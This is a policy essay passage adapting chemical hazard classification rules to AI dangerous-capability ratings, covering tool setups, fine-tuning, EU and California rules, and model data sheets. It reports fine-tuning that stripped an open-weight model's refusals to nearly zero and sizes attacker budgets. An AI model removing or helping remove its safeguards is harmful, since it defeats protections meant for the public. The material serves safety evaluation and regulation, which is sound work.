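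To choose the right formula, a classifier would have to know the steps, the model's chance of completing each one, and which steps each tool helps with. Testing the whole setup would usually be easier. The nearest thing to a general formula is probably Kim and colleagues' statistical model, which predicts results from the task, the AI model and the team's structure. It picks the best structure for 87% of new configurations but explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is useful for designing a team but too imprecise to decide whether a team crosses a threshold.

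### Four draft rules for untested setups

Without a reliable calculation, anyone classifying an AI system can use only the first two steps of the GHS order, which are to test the whole system or to reason from a similar setup that somebody has tested.

Several published proposals address how to test models with their tools and scaffolding. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will run in practice and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that biology tests treat models as agents with tools and together cover the steps on a path to harm. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* suggests treating the model and its scaffold as a single system if people will use them together.

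The four draft rules below are for setups that nobody has tested. They are based on the GHS bridging principles and are not part of any published proposal. All four require the same weights as the tested setup, since fine-tuning can change what a model does with its tools.

Under the *dilution* rule, a setup that differs from a tested one only in having fewer tools, fewer agents or a smaller token budget keeps the tested category. The rule covers only the removal of parts that add ability, so it doesn't apply to removing filters, reviewing agents or anything else that restrains the model. The biological tests fit this rule, because the models' pooled score was lower without tools. The rule fails when the removed part was lowering performance. On Kim and colleagues' planning tasks, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, so reducing the team to one agent would have improved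 performance. A developer applying this rule to a team should therefore test a single agent too.

Under the *concentration* rule, a tested setup that is already in the most severe category stays there when someone adds tools, agents or tokens, provided users can switch the additions off and return to the tested setup. OpenAI's Astra has the company's highest cyber rating, so another hacking tool could not raise it. GPT-5.5 is only rated High, so the rule does not apply, and new tools might lift it to Critical. The rule also covers only one hazard class at a time. If someone gave Astra protein design software, its cyber rating would not measure the risk from biological weapons.

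Under interpolation, if two tested setups are in the same category and differ only in a quantity, such as the token budget or the number of agents, a third setup with a value between theirs gets the same category. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with limits of one, three, six and nine helper agents, and it scored 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4% respectively. With a threshold at 90%, someone who had tested only the limits of one and nine would have classified the setups with limits of three and six correctly.

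Software versions come in order too, but they are not quantities. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that performance fluctuated from release to release, and that early versions sometimes outperformed later ones. The first and last releases could therefore both test below a threshold that a release between them exceeds. Interpolating between two different scaffolds makes even less sense, because nothing lies halfway between Codex CLI and CORE-Agent.

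The AI counterpart of an aerosol is the same setup delivered in another form, such as a phone app instead of a website. The new form keeps the tested category if it has the same instructions, tools and budget and does not let users change them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compares six models used directly and through several kinds of scaffolding, gives this idea some support. According to Starace's summary, its main finding is that scaffolding has a small effect on measured safety when the test format stays the same. Scaffolding also did not significantly lower scores on a control test of factual knowledge about AI.

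The delivery rule would fail when the system itself changes along with the way it is delivered. This can happen when a customer uses a programming interface to put the model in a new scaffold and run it thousands of times, or when a hosting company compresses the weights.

As with most of the chemical principles in Europe, builders should not combine these rules.

### Classifying Model M

Suppose a developer tests Model M on a simulated four-step attack, using a scale on which higher categories indicate greater capability. A model enters Category 1 if it ever completes the attack, and Category 2 if it can break into well-protected targets on its own. The developer makes 59 attempts with each of two setups, all at the same token budget. With the basic setup, a plain loop with a command line, Model M never succeeds, so it has no category. The scanner setup adds a program that looks for software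 flaws. With this setup, Model M succeeds four times, so it reaches Category 1 but not Category 2.

M's true chances are those of the four-step example, though the developer doesn't know this. The basic setup succeeds 0.8% of the time, so it had a 62% chance of failing all 59 attempts. The scanner raises the chance of success on one weak step to 90%, which brings the overall success rate to 7.3%. At that rate, 59 attempts were almost certain to include at least one success.

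Three companies now build products on M:

| Product | What differs from a tested setup | Rule | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code checker | Scanner setup with half the tokens | Dilution | Category 1 |
| Phone app | Basic setup, but users type on a phone | Delivery | No category |
| Security suite | Scanner setup plus a program that helps with the other weak step | None applies | At least Category 1, pending a test for Category 2 |

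The code checker may well be too weak to complete the attack, since it has only half the tokens. Its maker can try to show this with another 59 attempts, but the product keeps the category of the stronger setup until those attempts show it.

The phone app's classification is the most doubtful, because it relies on a test that found nothing. European authorities want more confidence in such data before they allow bridging from it, and AI regulators should be similarly careful. The maker would have to show that users cannot install tools or change the instructions. If users could install the scanner, the app would belong in Category 1.

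The security suite needs a test of its own. It is at least in Category 1, because a user can switch off the new program and return to the scanner setup. But M now completes the simulated attack 66% of the time, which no one could have predicted from the developer's two tests. Such a large jump could also mean that M can now break into better-protected targets. The maker should apply Category 2 safeguards until a test shows whether it can.

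Adding a tool to a setup below the top category is probably the most common change builders make, and none of the four rules covers it. Bridging can therefore save AI companies fewer tests than it saves paint makers.

### Testing at the strongest plausible setup

The alternative is to test each model once, in the strongest setup somebody could plausibly build, and give every product based on it the resulting category. Gundlach and colleagues recommend something close to this for leaderboards. They would measure the most a model can do by running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. For M, this approach would put the code checker, the phone app and the security suite in one category without any argument about bridging.

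It suits models with open weights especially well, because their users can build whatever tools and scaffolding they like. It also removes the incentive developers would have to test a weak setup if they could choose the setup themselves.

Finding the strongest setup can be expensive. A model with ten optional tools has 1,024 possible combinations. The earlier estimate for a simulated company network was roughly $5,000 for 59 attempts. At that rate, testing every combination would cost about $5 million for one scaffold. Testers could start with all ten tools switched on, but badly matched tools can lower a score, so they would also have to try some smaller sets. Staff time adds to the cost. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its work on time horizons.

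Taking the best of many results can also overstate a model's success rate. If a tester tries twenty equally good scaffolds, the best score will be partly luck. This matters little when one genuine success is enough to place a model in a category. When the category requires a success rate, such as 50%, the tester should choose the best scaffold in one round of attempts and measure its success rate in another.

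A more serious objection is that some products would get too severe a category. The phone app would carry the same classification as the security suite, although its users cannot reach the scanner. Its maker would have little reason to keep the app limited, and buyers might stop paying attention to a label that appears on so many products. The rules for chemical mixtures avoid this problem by allowing a product with a small amount of poison to get a milder category than the poison itself.

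Worst-case testing also misses the effect of tools that do not exist yet. If nobody had written the security suite's second program when M's developer looked for the strongest setup, the developer would have measured a success rate of about 7%. If the program then appeared a few months later, the same weights would reach 66%, and even a thorough test would be badly out of date.

Retesting after every software update would be impractical. The five programming scaffolds that Ben Sghaier and colleagues followed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and most of those releases probably don't matter. A more workable rule, also a new suggestion, would be to retest at fixed intervals, and sooner if a new tool or scaffold pushes any comparable model over a threshold. Developers would then check their own models when another developer made such a discovery.

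Other AI models complicate the search further, because the strongest plausible team for M might include a different model that does most of the task. If that model succeeds 60% of the time alone and 66% with M, attributing the whole 66% to M would be misleading. Testers should therefore also run that model alone, and classify the team separately if neither model could reach the category without the other.

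The two approaches work best together. The weights would get a default category based on their strongest plausible setup, and every product built on them would inherit that category. A builder could get a milder category by testing the finished product as users will receive it, and could then use the four rules for close variants of that product. The phone app would start in the same category as the security suite, and its maker would have to pay for a test to get a milder one.

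## Classifying fine-tuned and updated models

All four draft rules for tools and scaffolding require the same weights as in the tested setup. But developers keep training their models after release, and customers fine-tune them. Whoever classifies the changed model could compare the change to a new batch of paint, a paint with one ingredient replaced, or a chemical reaction. Each comparison calls for different tests.

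### A new batch, a similar mixture or a reaction

Copies of finished weights don't need a batching rule because, unlike two drums of paint, they are identical. Such a rule would apply when somebody repeats the training with the same base model, data, method and software, so that only the random seed differs. The seed is the number that determines the order of the examples and other random choices in training.

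Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, measured how much such runs differ. They trained nine language models to spot invented answers, using four amounts of data, and ran each of the 36 combinations 59 times. One combination averaged 0.884, where guessing gives 0.5. Most of its runs scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 fell below the required 0.70, and several were close to guessing. Anyone who tested only one run would probably have missed the problem.

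These runs failed by learning too little of a harmless skill. The experiment did not measure whether a run could turn out more capable than the tested one, which is the worry with dangerous capabilities. A service that trains a separate model for each customer could still use the same method. If it tested 59 runs of a recipe and none reached a category, the share of runs that do would probably be below 5%. Nobody will train a leading model 59 times, so its developer should test the weights it releases.

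The GHS rule for substantially similar mixtures is a closer analogy for a change of training data. Suppose a developer has tested a model fine-tuned on tax law and wants to apply the result to one fine-tuned on contract law. By analogy with the chemical rule, both models should start from the same base and use the same method and about the same amount of data. The new data should be no more hazardous than the old, and the developer would need evidence that they do not affect the rest of the model, such as its refusals.

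That evidence is hard to get without testing the new model. BERT-base, a small model in the same experiment, passed in all 59 runs on its original task. When Choi and colleagues kept the training settings but changed the data, the model failed in 20 of 29 runs with dialogue data and 5 of 29 with summary data. Fine-tuning can also have side effects on safety. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example in which fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%.

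Fine-tuning therefore looks most like a reaction. The new data change the model's weights, and nobody can calculate the result from the data and the original model. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research center, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) say they know of no technique for bounding in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior, and they doubt that one will appear soon. The GHS defines a mixture as ingredients that do not react with each other, so the product of a reaction needs its own classification.

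Taken literally, this would require a full set of dangerous-capability tests for every fine-tuned model, even one that sorts customer emails. The GHS makes an exception for slow reactions that create too little of a new substance to matter. A workable AI rule could likewise treat every fine-tuned model as a new product unless a short test shows it is close enough to a tested one. The main difficulty is deciding what the short test has to show.

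### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The EU already has a rule of this kind. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer can rely partly on an earlier assessment if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer checks this separately for each kind of risk, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
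- The model scores no higher than the reference model on light tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires for that risk. This exemption resembles the rule for substantially similar mixtures, but it is one-sided because a new AI model may be weaker than its reference, whereas a replacement ingredient must be in the same hazard category as the original.

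The condition on tendencies and safeguards matters because test scores alone would miss some dangerous changes. Someone could train a model to stop refusing harmful requests without changing its scores on harmless questions. That model would pass the comparison of scores but fail the comparison of safeguards.

Light tests can also miss small gains. On a test with 200 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the test could not reliably detect a real improvement of two points. The Code tells developers to allow for such errors with a safety margin but does not specify its size.

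Small gains could add up if each version served as the reference for the next. The Code appears to prevent this by requiring that a reference model has completed the full assessment itself. Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 are exempt from this requirement, but that seems a minor gap, since a new model must not score higher than the old one it relies on.

For updates to a single model, the Code works more like the batching rule. Developers must revise their risk report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change, such as further training, new tools or a larger computing budget, has materially undermined it. If the developer makes the change on purpose, it must finish a full assessment before releasing the new version. Developers also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which can depend on time, training compute or who has access. For its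 most capable models, a developer must update the report at least every six months unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed.

The six-month rule is a useful addition to batching because it applies even if no one notices a difference. The other triggers depend on the developer's judgment of what is material, and two developers could judge the same update differently.

### Legal rules for modified models

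The Code applies to developers, and someone who modifies another company's model may count as one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes that Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes do not alter this rule. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models.

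The Commission's guidelines treat the one-third figure as an indicative criterion for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This leaves some room to treat a smaller change as significant, though the FAQ gives modifiers little reason to expect it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the legal position of some modified models remains unclear, partly because the law does not clearly define "model".

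The original developer, by contrast, keeps its duties however little compute an update uses, because the guidelines treat all its later training of the model as part of the same model's lifecycle. This too resembles the batching rule, which covers only batches from the same supplier.

A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original compute applies a third of the legal threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Oddly, if the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations, a modifier who knows this can use up to 10^25 before becoming a provider, while one who doesn't know can use only a third as much.

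California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for the total compute used in the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it crosses the threshold. An outside company that adds a small fine-tune to somebody else's model probably does not, because the threshold applies to the compute that company has used itself.

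SB 53 also requires new transparency reports for modified models but lets large developers decide when a modification calls for one. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), their frameworks must define when a model is "substantially modified enough to require" a new report. The same change can therefore require a report from one developer but not from another.

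An earlier Californian bill had a separate compute threshold for fine-tuned models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it also defined "post-training modification" broadly enough to include giving a model tools, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. That definition covers the changes that matter, but almost every company that builds a product on a model would fall under it.

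| Rule | What triggers new duties or tests | Closest chemical rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, comparison with a reference model | Higher scores, new ways to cause harm or weaker safeguards | Substantially similar mixtures | Light tests can miss small gains |
| EU Code, report updates | A material change | Batching | Developers judge what is material |
| EU guidelines for modifiers | Over a third of the original compute | Cut-off value | Ignores what the training teaches |
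| SB 53, definition of a frontier model | Over 10^26 operations in total | Cut-off value for a sum of ingredients | Ignores what the training teaches |
| SB 53, transparency reports | The developer's own definition | Batching | Definitions can differ |

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, and they reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but unable to train such a model from scratch.

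Additional reinforcement learning easily removed the safeguards, cutting the refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. Researchers had already removed safeguards from other open-weight models by fine-tuning, and "uncensored" versions of several were in circulation.

Removing refusals also changed the biology results. On one test of knowledge relevant to biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. Across external biology tests, it performed about as well as o3, an OpenAI model below the company's High threshold, and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model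 DeepSeek R1 with web access.

The researchers trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Without hints, it succeeded on none of the five simulated networks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy tool use, which training on hacking did little to fix. Repeated attempts could partly make up for these weaknesses, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones.

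OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area. This is reassuring about gpt-oss, though OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolding simple. The result is also weak evidence about later models. By July 2026 another open-weight model, Kimi K3, had completed the simulated attack on a company network.

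Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser, so fine-tuning largely exposed an ability that the original training had already produced. The hazard of the released version is therefore hard to judge from its own scores, which is a good reason to classify open-weight models with their refusals removed.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would be much more dangerous than existing open-weight models, and found that on most biology tests some other model scored about as high. That comparison helps with a release decision, but it should not affect the model's category. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little.

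### Compute as a cut-off value

The one-third rule is a kind of cut-off value, but it uses the same figure for every hazard. GHS cut-offs vary with the hazard and can be as low as 0.1%.

A rough calculation shows how much it permits. Suppose a model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so that a third is 10^25. If a graphics processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a budget of $1 million buys 500,000 hours:

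500,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

That is 2.4% of the original compute. Even $9 million would buy only about 22%, so an attacker with the budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined would stay below the threshold. Reaching it would cost about $14 million. A publisher that spent slightly more than that on training the model to write better Portuguese would cross the threshold and take on a developer's duties, even though the change made nobody less safe.

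A model can also learn a narrow skill from a small amount of data. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, BERT-base reached a typical score of 0.97 at spotting invented answers after 120 training steps on 500 examples. That task is harmless and much simpler than attacking a network, but the result shows that the amount of training is a poor guide to what a model gains from it.

The Commission has a reasonable argument for a high threshold. It wants to spare the many companies whose fine-tuning changes little from a provider's duties, and it expects few modifications to exceed the one-third threshold for now. The rule is easy to check. But it only determines who has duties, so modifications below the threshold are not necessarily safe. As worded, it also seems to let two companies each add 20% in turn without either becoming a provider.

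Other triggers also have problems, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists several of them. A rule could apply to anyone who fine-tunes on data about weapons, but it may be impossible to separate such data from ordinary biology data. It could apply when the model's abilities improve, which is closer to the actual concern but requires a test after the modification. It could also depend on how the modifier releases the model, but other kinds of release might then become more common.

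Companies may also choose methods that a rule does not cover. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company could adapt a high-risk system through its prompts instead of its weights, then argue that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same. A trigger based on test results would make this harder because it would apply regardless of the method.

### Defining a new model by its behavior

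Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring how much a modification changes a model's behavior. Storing the weights in another format or running them on different chips then needs no test if the output stays the same. Compressing the weights does change the output, usually for the worse.

For other changes they suggest two measures. One compares the models' levels in four broad abilities and adds up the differences. The other compares their answers to individual questions and corrects for agreement by chance:

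similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would agree about 65% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² ÷ 3). If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.7. Identical models that are always certain of their answers would score 1.

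Pacchiardi and colleagues lean toward comparing broad abilities, since the law defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks. This is probably the wrong choice for dangerous capabilities. A model that improves by two levels in one ability has moved a distance of 2, and so has a model that gets half a level worse in all four, but only the first might need a more severe category. The four broad abilities may also hardly change if a model improves only at something as narrow as finding software flaws.

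Comparing individual answers works better for narrow changes, but only if the questions cover what changed. Neither measure would detect the loss of refusals if all the questions were harmless. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same. They leave that problem to later work, and they leave policymakers to set the threshold for counting a model as new.

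A classification system could avoid choosing such a threshold, because it would only matter whether an update could change a model's category, not whether the updated model is "new". Measures of behavior would then help evaluators choose which modified models to test first, but the test for the category itself would determine the classification.

### Model M with new weights

For example, suppose that training Model M, the invented model from the tool examples, took 3 × 10^25 operations. The model is in Category 1 because it completed the simulated attack with a scanner. Users of the phone app cannot install tools. Its maker tested the app separately, and it received no category after 59 failed attempts.

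| Version of M | Training compute added | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update by the developer | 10^24 (3%) | A check for Category 2, and a repeat of every test that kept a product out of a category |
| Specialist fine-tune by a security company | 3 × 10^23 (1%) | Full tests |
| Distilled copy by the developer | Separate, smaller model | A short comparison to keep M's category, and 59 attempts to get a milder one |
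| Open-weight release | None before release | Worst-case fine-tuning and full tests |

The routine update makes M a somewhat better programmer. The updated model can keep Category 1 without a new test, because treating it as less capable would need evidence. The developer should still check whether it now reaches Category 2, starting with light tests and running the full test if the light ones show a gain.

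The phone app's result is less secure. Suppose the update raises M's chance of success on each of its two weak steps from 10% to 20%. Without tools, M now completes the attack 3.2% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9) instead of 0.8%. In another 59 attempts, it would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. The app's maker cannot rely on the old version's failures, even though a light test might show almost no difference between the two versions.

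The security company fine-tunes M to find flaws in its clients' software. The fine-tuning uses 1% of M's original compute, far below the EU's one-third line, and M is too small for California's threshold. But if fine-tuning raises the success rate on both weak steps to 50%, the model completes the attack 20% of the time without any tools. The fine-tuned model needs the full set of cyber tests, including the one for Category 2, and a check on whether it still refuses dangerous requests in other areas. If the company fine-tunes M through the developer's interface and never holds the weights, the Commission might treat the developer as the modifier, and the developer's duties would then cover the change.

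In distillation, a smaller model is trained to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The copy has none of M's weights, so batching does not apply, but the EU Code's comparison with a reference model may apply. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of a model together. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and gives a smaller one similar safeguards, it can rely on the largest model's assessment for the smaller one. This is close to the dilution principle. To rely on M's assessment in the same way, M's developer would have to check that the copy scores no higher than M and still refuses what M refuses.

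An outsider who distilled M from its public answers could not do the same and would have to test the copy from the beginning. The Code requires enough knowledge of the reference model to assess it, including access to its weights if another company developed it.

A weaker copy can be more useful to an attacker than M if it is cheaper to run. If the copy succeeds 2% of the time with the scanner, compared with 7.3% for M, but costs a tenth as much per attempt, an attacker can make ten attempts for the price of one with M. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is about 18%. The two models should therefore be compared at equal spending as well as at equal numbers of attempts.

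Releasing M's weights does not change the model at first, but it lets anyone carry out the specialist fine-tune, remove the refusals and add both tools that help with the weak steps. The developer should therefore do all of this before the release and classify M by the strongest result. In its model card, OpenAI similarly calls for tests of the changes that a malicious user could feasibly make. A shared standard would have to fix the attacker's budget as well as the number of attempts, because a developer that spent $10,000 on fine-tuning could easily get a milder category than one that spent $5 million.

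That budget will buy more each year as computing and training methods improve, so the developer should repeat the test at intervals. If a later test puts M in a higher category, the developer can reclassify it and warn others, but cannot take back the published weights. If M comes close to Category 2 in the worst-case test, it would be safer to treat it as Category 2 before publishing the weights.

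## Passing the classification on to those who build with the model

The maker of the phone app cannot know which tools Model M's developer tested, or whether the weights have changed, unless the developer discloses it. A paint maker who buys a solvent blend likewise depends on the supplier to say what is in it, in what amounts, and how toxic each ingredient is. Under the GHS, suppliers pass this on through labels and safety data sheets. AI developers publish a good deal about their models, but little of it would help a builder classify a product.

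### Labels and the 16-section data sheet

A GHS label has hazard pictograms, a signal word, hazard statements, precautionary statements, the product's name and the supplier's contact details. Suppliers may not replace "Fatal if swallowed" with a gentler phrase. Precautionary advice, such as what protection to wear, is less uniform. If a product has several hazards, "Danger" replaces "Warning" and the skull and crossbones replaces the exclamation mark, but nearly all the hazard statements stay on the label.

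The label gives the result of the classification without the numbers behind it. Those are in the safety data sheet, which has 16 sections in a fixed order, covering everything from first aid and firefighting to transport and disposal. Someone classifying a new mixture mainly needs four of them:

- Section 2 gives the product's hazard classes and categories.
- Section 3 names the hazardous ingredients above their cut-off values, with their concentrations.
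- Section 10 covers dangerous reactions and materials to keep apart.
- Section 11 gives toxicity data, including the acute toxicity estimates that go into the additivity formula.

Section 10 is useful because the formula assumes that ingredients do not react. American sheets must now also cover interactive effects in Section 11, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Updates Hazard Communication Standard*. If any required information is unavailable, the supplier must say so on the sheet.

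Some authorities also require safety data sheets for mixtures that are not hazardous enough to be classified but contain at least 1% of an acutely toxic ingredient. This helps the next company in the supply chain, which may combine the mixture with others that contain the same ingredient.

### Trade secrets, updates and unknown toxicity

Suppliers often want to keep their formulas secret. The United Nations advises governments to limit this secrecy to the names of substances and their concentrations, so a supplier that withholds the name of a poison must still disclose that the product is poisonous. The supplier must also state on the label or safety data sheet that information has been withheld. Authorities can demand that information, and a doctor treating a poisoned worker can get whatever the treatment requires. Outside emergencies, health professionals and workers can also ask for it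 if they give specific reasons and agree to keep it confidential. If anyone challenges the secrecy, the supplier has to justify it.

Withholding even just an ingredient's concentration can leave the next company unsure of its own product's category. Under a 2024 American rule, suppliers can withhold the exact percentage but must give a range from a fixed list, as Chemical Processing's *OSHA Updates Hazard Communication Standard* explains. Suppose a cleaner is half water and half a purchased blend, and the blend's only toxic ingredient has an LD50 of 30 mg/kg and a stated concentration of 10% to 30%. The cleaner contains 5% to 15% of that ingredient, so its calculated LD50 is between 200 and 600 mg/kg, which could put it in Category 3 or Category 4. A cautious manufacturer would assume the highest concentration and choose Category 3.

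Suppliers should update labels and sheets promptly when they receive "new and significant" information, even if it does not change the category. They should also review the underlying data, typically every three to five years, even if they have received nothing new.

Suppliers must also state, on the label or data sheet, what percentage of a mixture consists of ingredients with unknown acute toxicity once it reaches 1%. The formula is corrected for these ingredients only above 10%, so if they make up 5% of a mixture, the statement is the only sign that the calculation left them out.

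### How often data sheets are wrong

Textination's *ECHA* (2024) reprints the results of an inspection project by the European Chemicals Agency. Inspectors in 28 European countries checked more than 2,500 safety data sheets and found that 35% did not comply with the rules. SDS Manager's *1 in 3 EU Safety Data Sheets Failed ECHA's Compliance Check* reports that some companies received fines or even criminal complaints.

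The agency considers this an improvement on its earlier projects. One of those, with about 1,200 inspections, found non-compliant sheets at 52% of companies, according to ECHA's *Preliminary results of enforcement project point to high rates of incompliance*. The difference between 52% and 35% does not by itself show an improvement, because the first figure counts companies and the second counts sheets. If 35% of sheets were faulty and inspectors checked two at each company, about 58% of companies (1 − 0.65²) would have at least one faulty sheet.

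About a third of the safety data sheets checked were non-compliant, even though these documents have a standard format, a legal basis and inspectors. Some faults are minor, so a non-compliant sheet does not always lead to a wrong classification. AI data sheets without inspectors would probably be non-compliant more often.

### What AI developers pass on

AI developers usually describe their safety tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) adds a more formal document, a form that developers fill in with information for the EU's AI Office, national authorities, and "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own systems. Developers must keep the form up to date and store old versions for ten years.

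The *Model Documentation Form* gives builders the model's name and version, any earlier models it derives from, its permitted uses, and the software and hardware it needs. It has no entry for dangerous-capability results. Only the authorities receive the training compute listed on the form, although companies that modify a model need that number to apply the EU's one-third rule.

If builders ask for more information, developers have to supply, normally within 14 days, whatever the builders need to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations or to comply with the AI Act. This could include the tested configuration, but developers can invoke trade secrets, and builders have to know what to ask for.

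The AI Office gets far more information. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which applies to the most advanced models, developers send it a report on how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model's capabilities. They include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and may redact the report only where national security law requires it. If a public summary is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks, they publish one with sensitive details removed. A company that mixes chemicals receives most of the data it needs to classify its product, whereas in the EU's system for AI most of the corresponding data go only to the regulator.

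### How complete the AI reports are

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three system cards from spring 2025 against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They chose cards that were unusually detailed for the time. The best-documented test in each card at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI's o3, 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven criteria went unmet in all three cards, including a full account of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would overturn the conclusions. The cards predate the standard, so later ones may be better.

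One of their examples shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1 on a test of virology skills, which suggested no progress. It had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When the test's creators later used their recommended format, which requires a model to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Ordinary benchmark results are no better documented. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the token limit. When developers and outsiders reported on the same thing, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party reported results. Where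 several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. The data come from a community repository, which may lack details that the original reports contain.

Reporting may also be getting worse. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. They had changed the questions and added companies, which may explain part of the drop, but they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share. The three highest scorers, led by IBM with 95, all sell mainly to other businesses. This is mildly encouraging for builders because it suggests that business customers can get information when they insist on it. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged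 36.

Many system cards also mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

### A data sheet for Model M

A builder can classify a product without a hundred-page system card. The one-page sheet below is a new proposal for Model M, the invented model from the earlier examples.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | M, version 1, available through the developer's interface; weights not published |
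| Cyberattacks | Category 1 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not classified, because no shared test exists |
| Automated AI research | No category; pace of progress less than double the baseline |
| Basic setup (plain loop, command line) | 0 successes in 59 attempts at the simulated attack |
| Scanner setup (basic setup plus flaw scanner) | 4 successes in 59 attempts; true rate probably between 2% and 16% |
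| Budget | 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Elicitation | Ten working days of tuning per setup; refusals and filters off; no internet |
| Untested tools | 8 of the 10 tools the developer offers, all outside tools, and all teams of agents |
| Changes that void the classification | Added tools or agents, a larger token budget, or any change to the weights, including updates and fine-tuning |
| Withheld | Attack tasks, prompts, records of attempts, and success rates for single steps; the regulator has them |
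| Next review | In six months, or sooner if a new tool moves a comparable model into a higher category |

"No category" means that somebody applied the criteria and M fell below them, while "not classified" means that nobody knows whether M meets them. The entries are deliberately different because, if both were blank, a builder could easily mistake the lack of a biological test for a reassuring result.

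The entry for untested tools corresponds to the statement on unknown toxicity, but it is less informative because a single tool can account for most of the difference, as one did in the security suite. If eight of ten tools are untested, it does not follow that M's classification is 80% uncertain.

A product still has a classification after a change voids the original one. For example, a builder that only adds to the scanner setup keeps Category 1 as a minimum while testing for Category 2.

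The timing of updates matters more for AI models than for chemicals, because an AI developer can replace the model in every customer's product overnight. When a solvent supplier changes a recipe, the drums already in a customer's warehouse stay the same. AI developers should therefore send the new sheet before the update and keep the old model available while builders repeat their tests.

Each builder would then write a sheet for its own product, with M's version number in the place where a chemical sheet lists ingredients.

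### Would the sheet help misusers?

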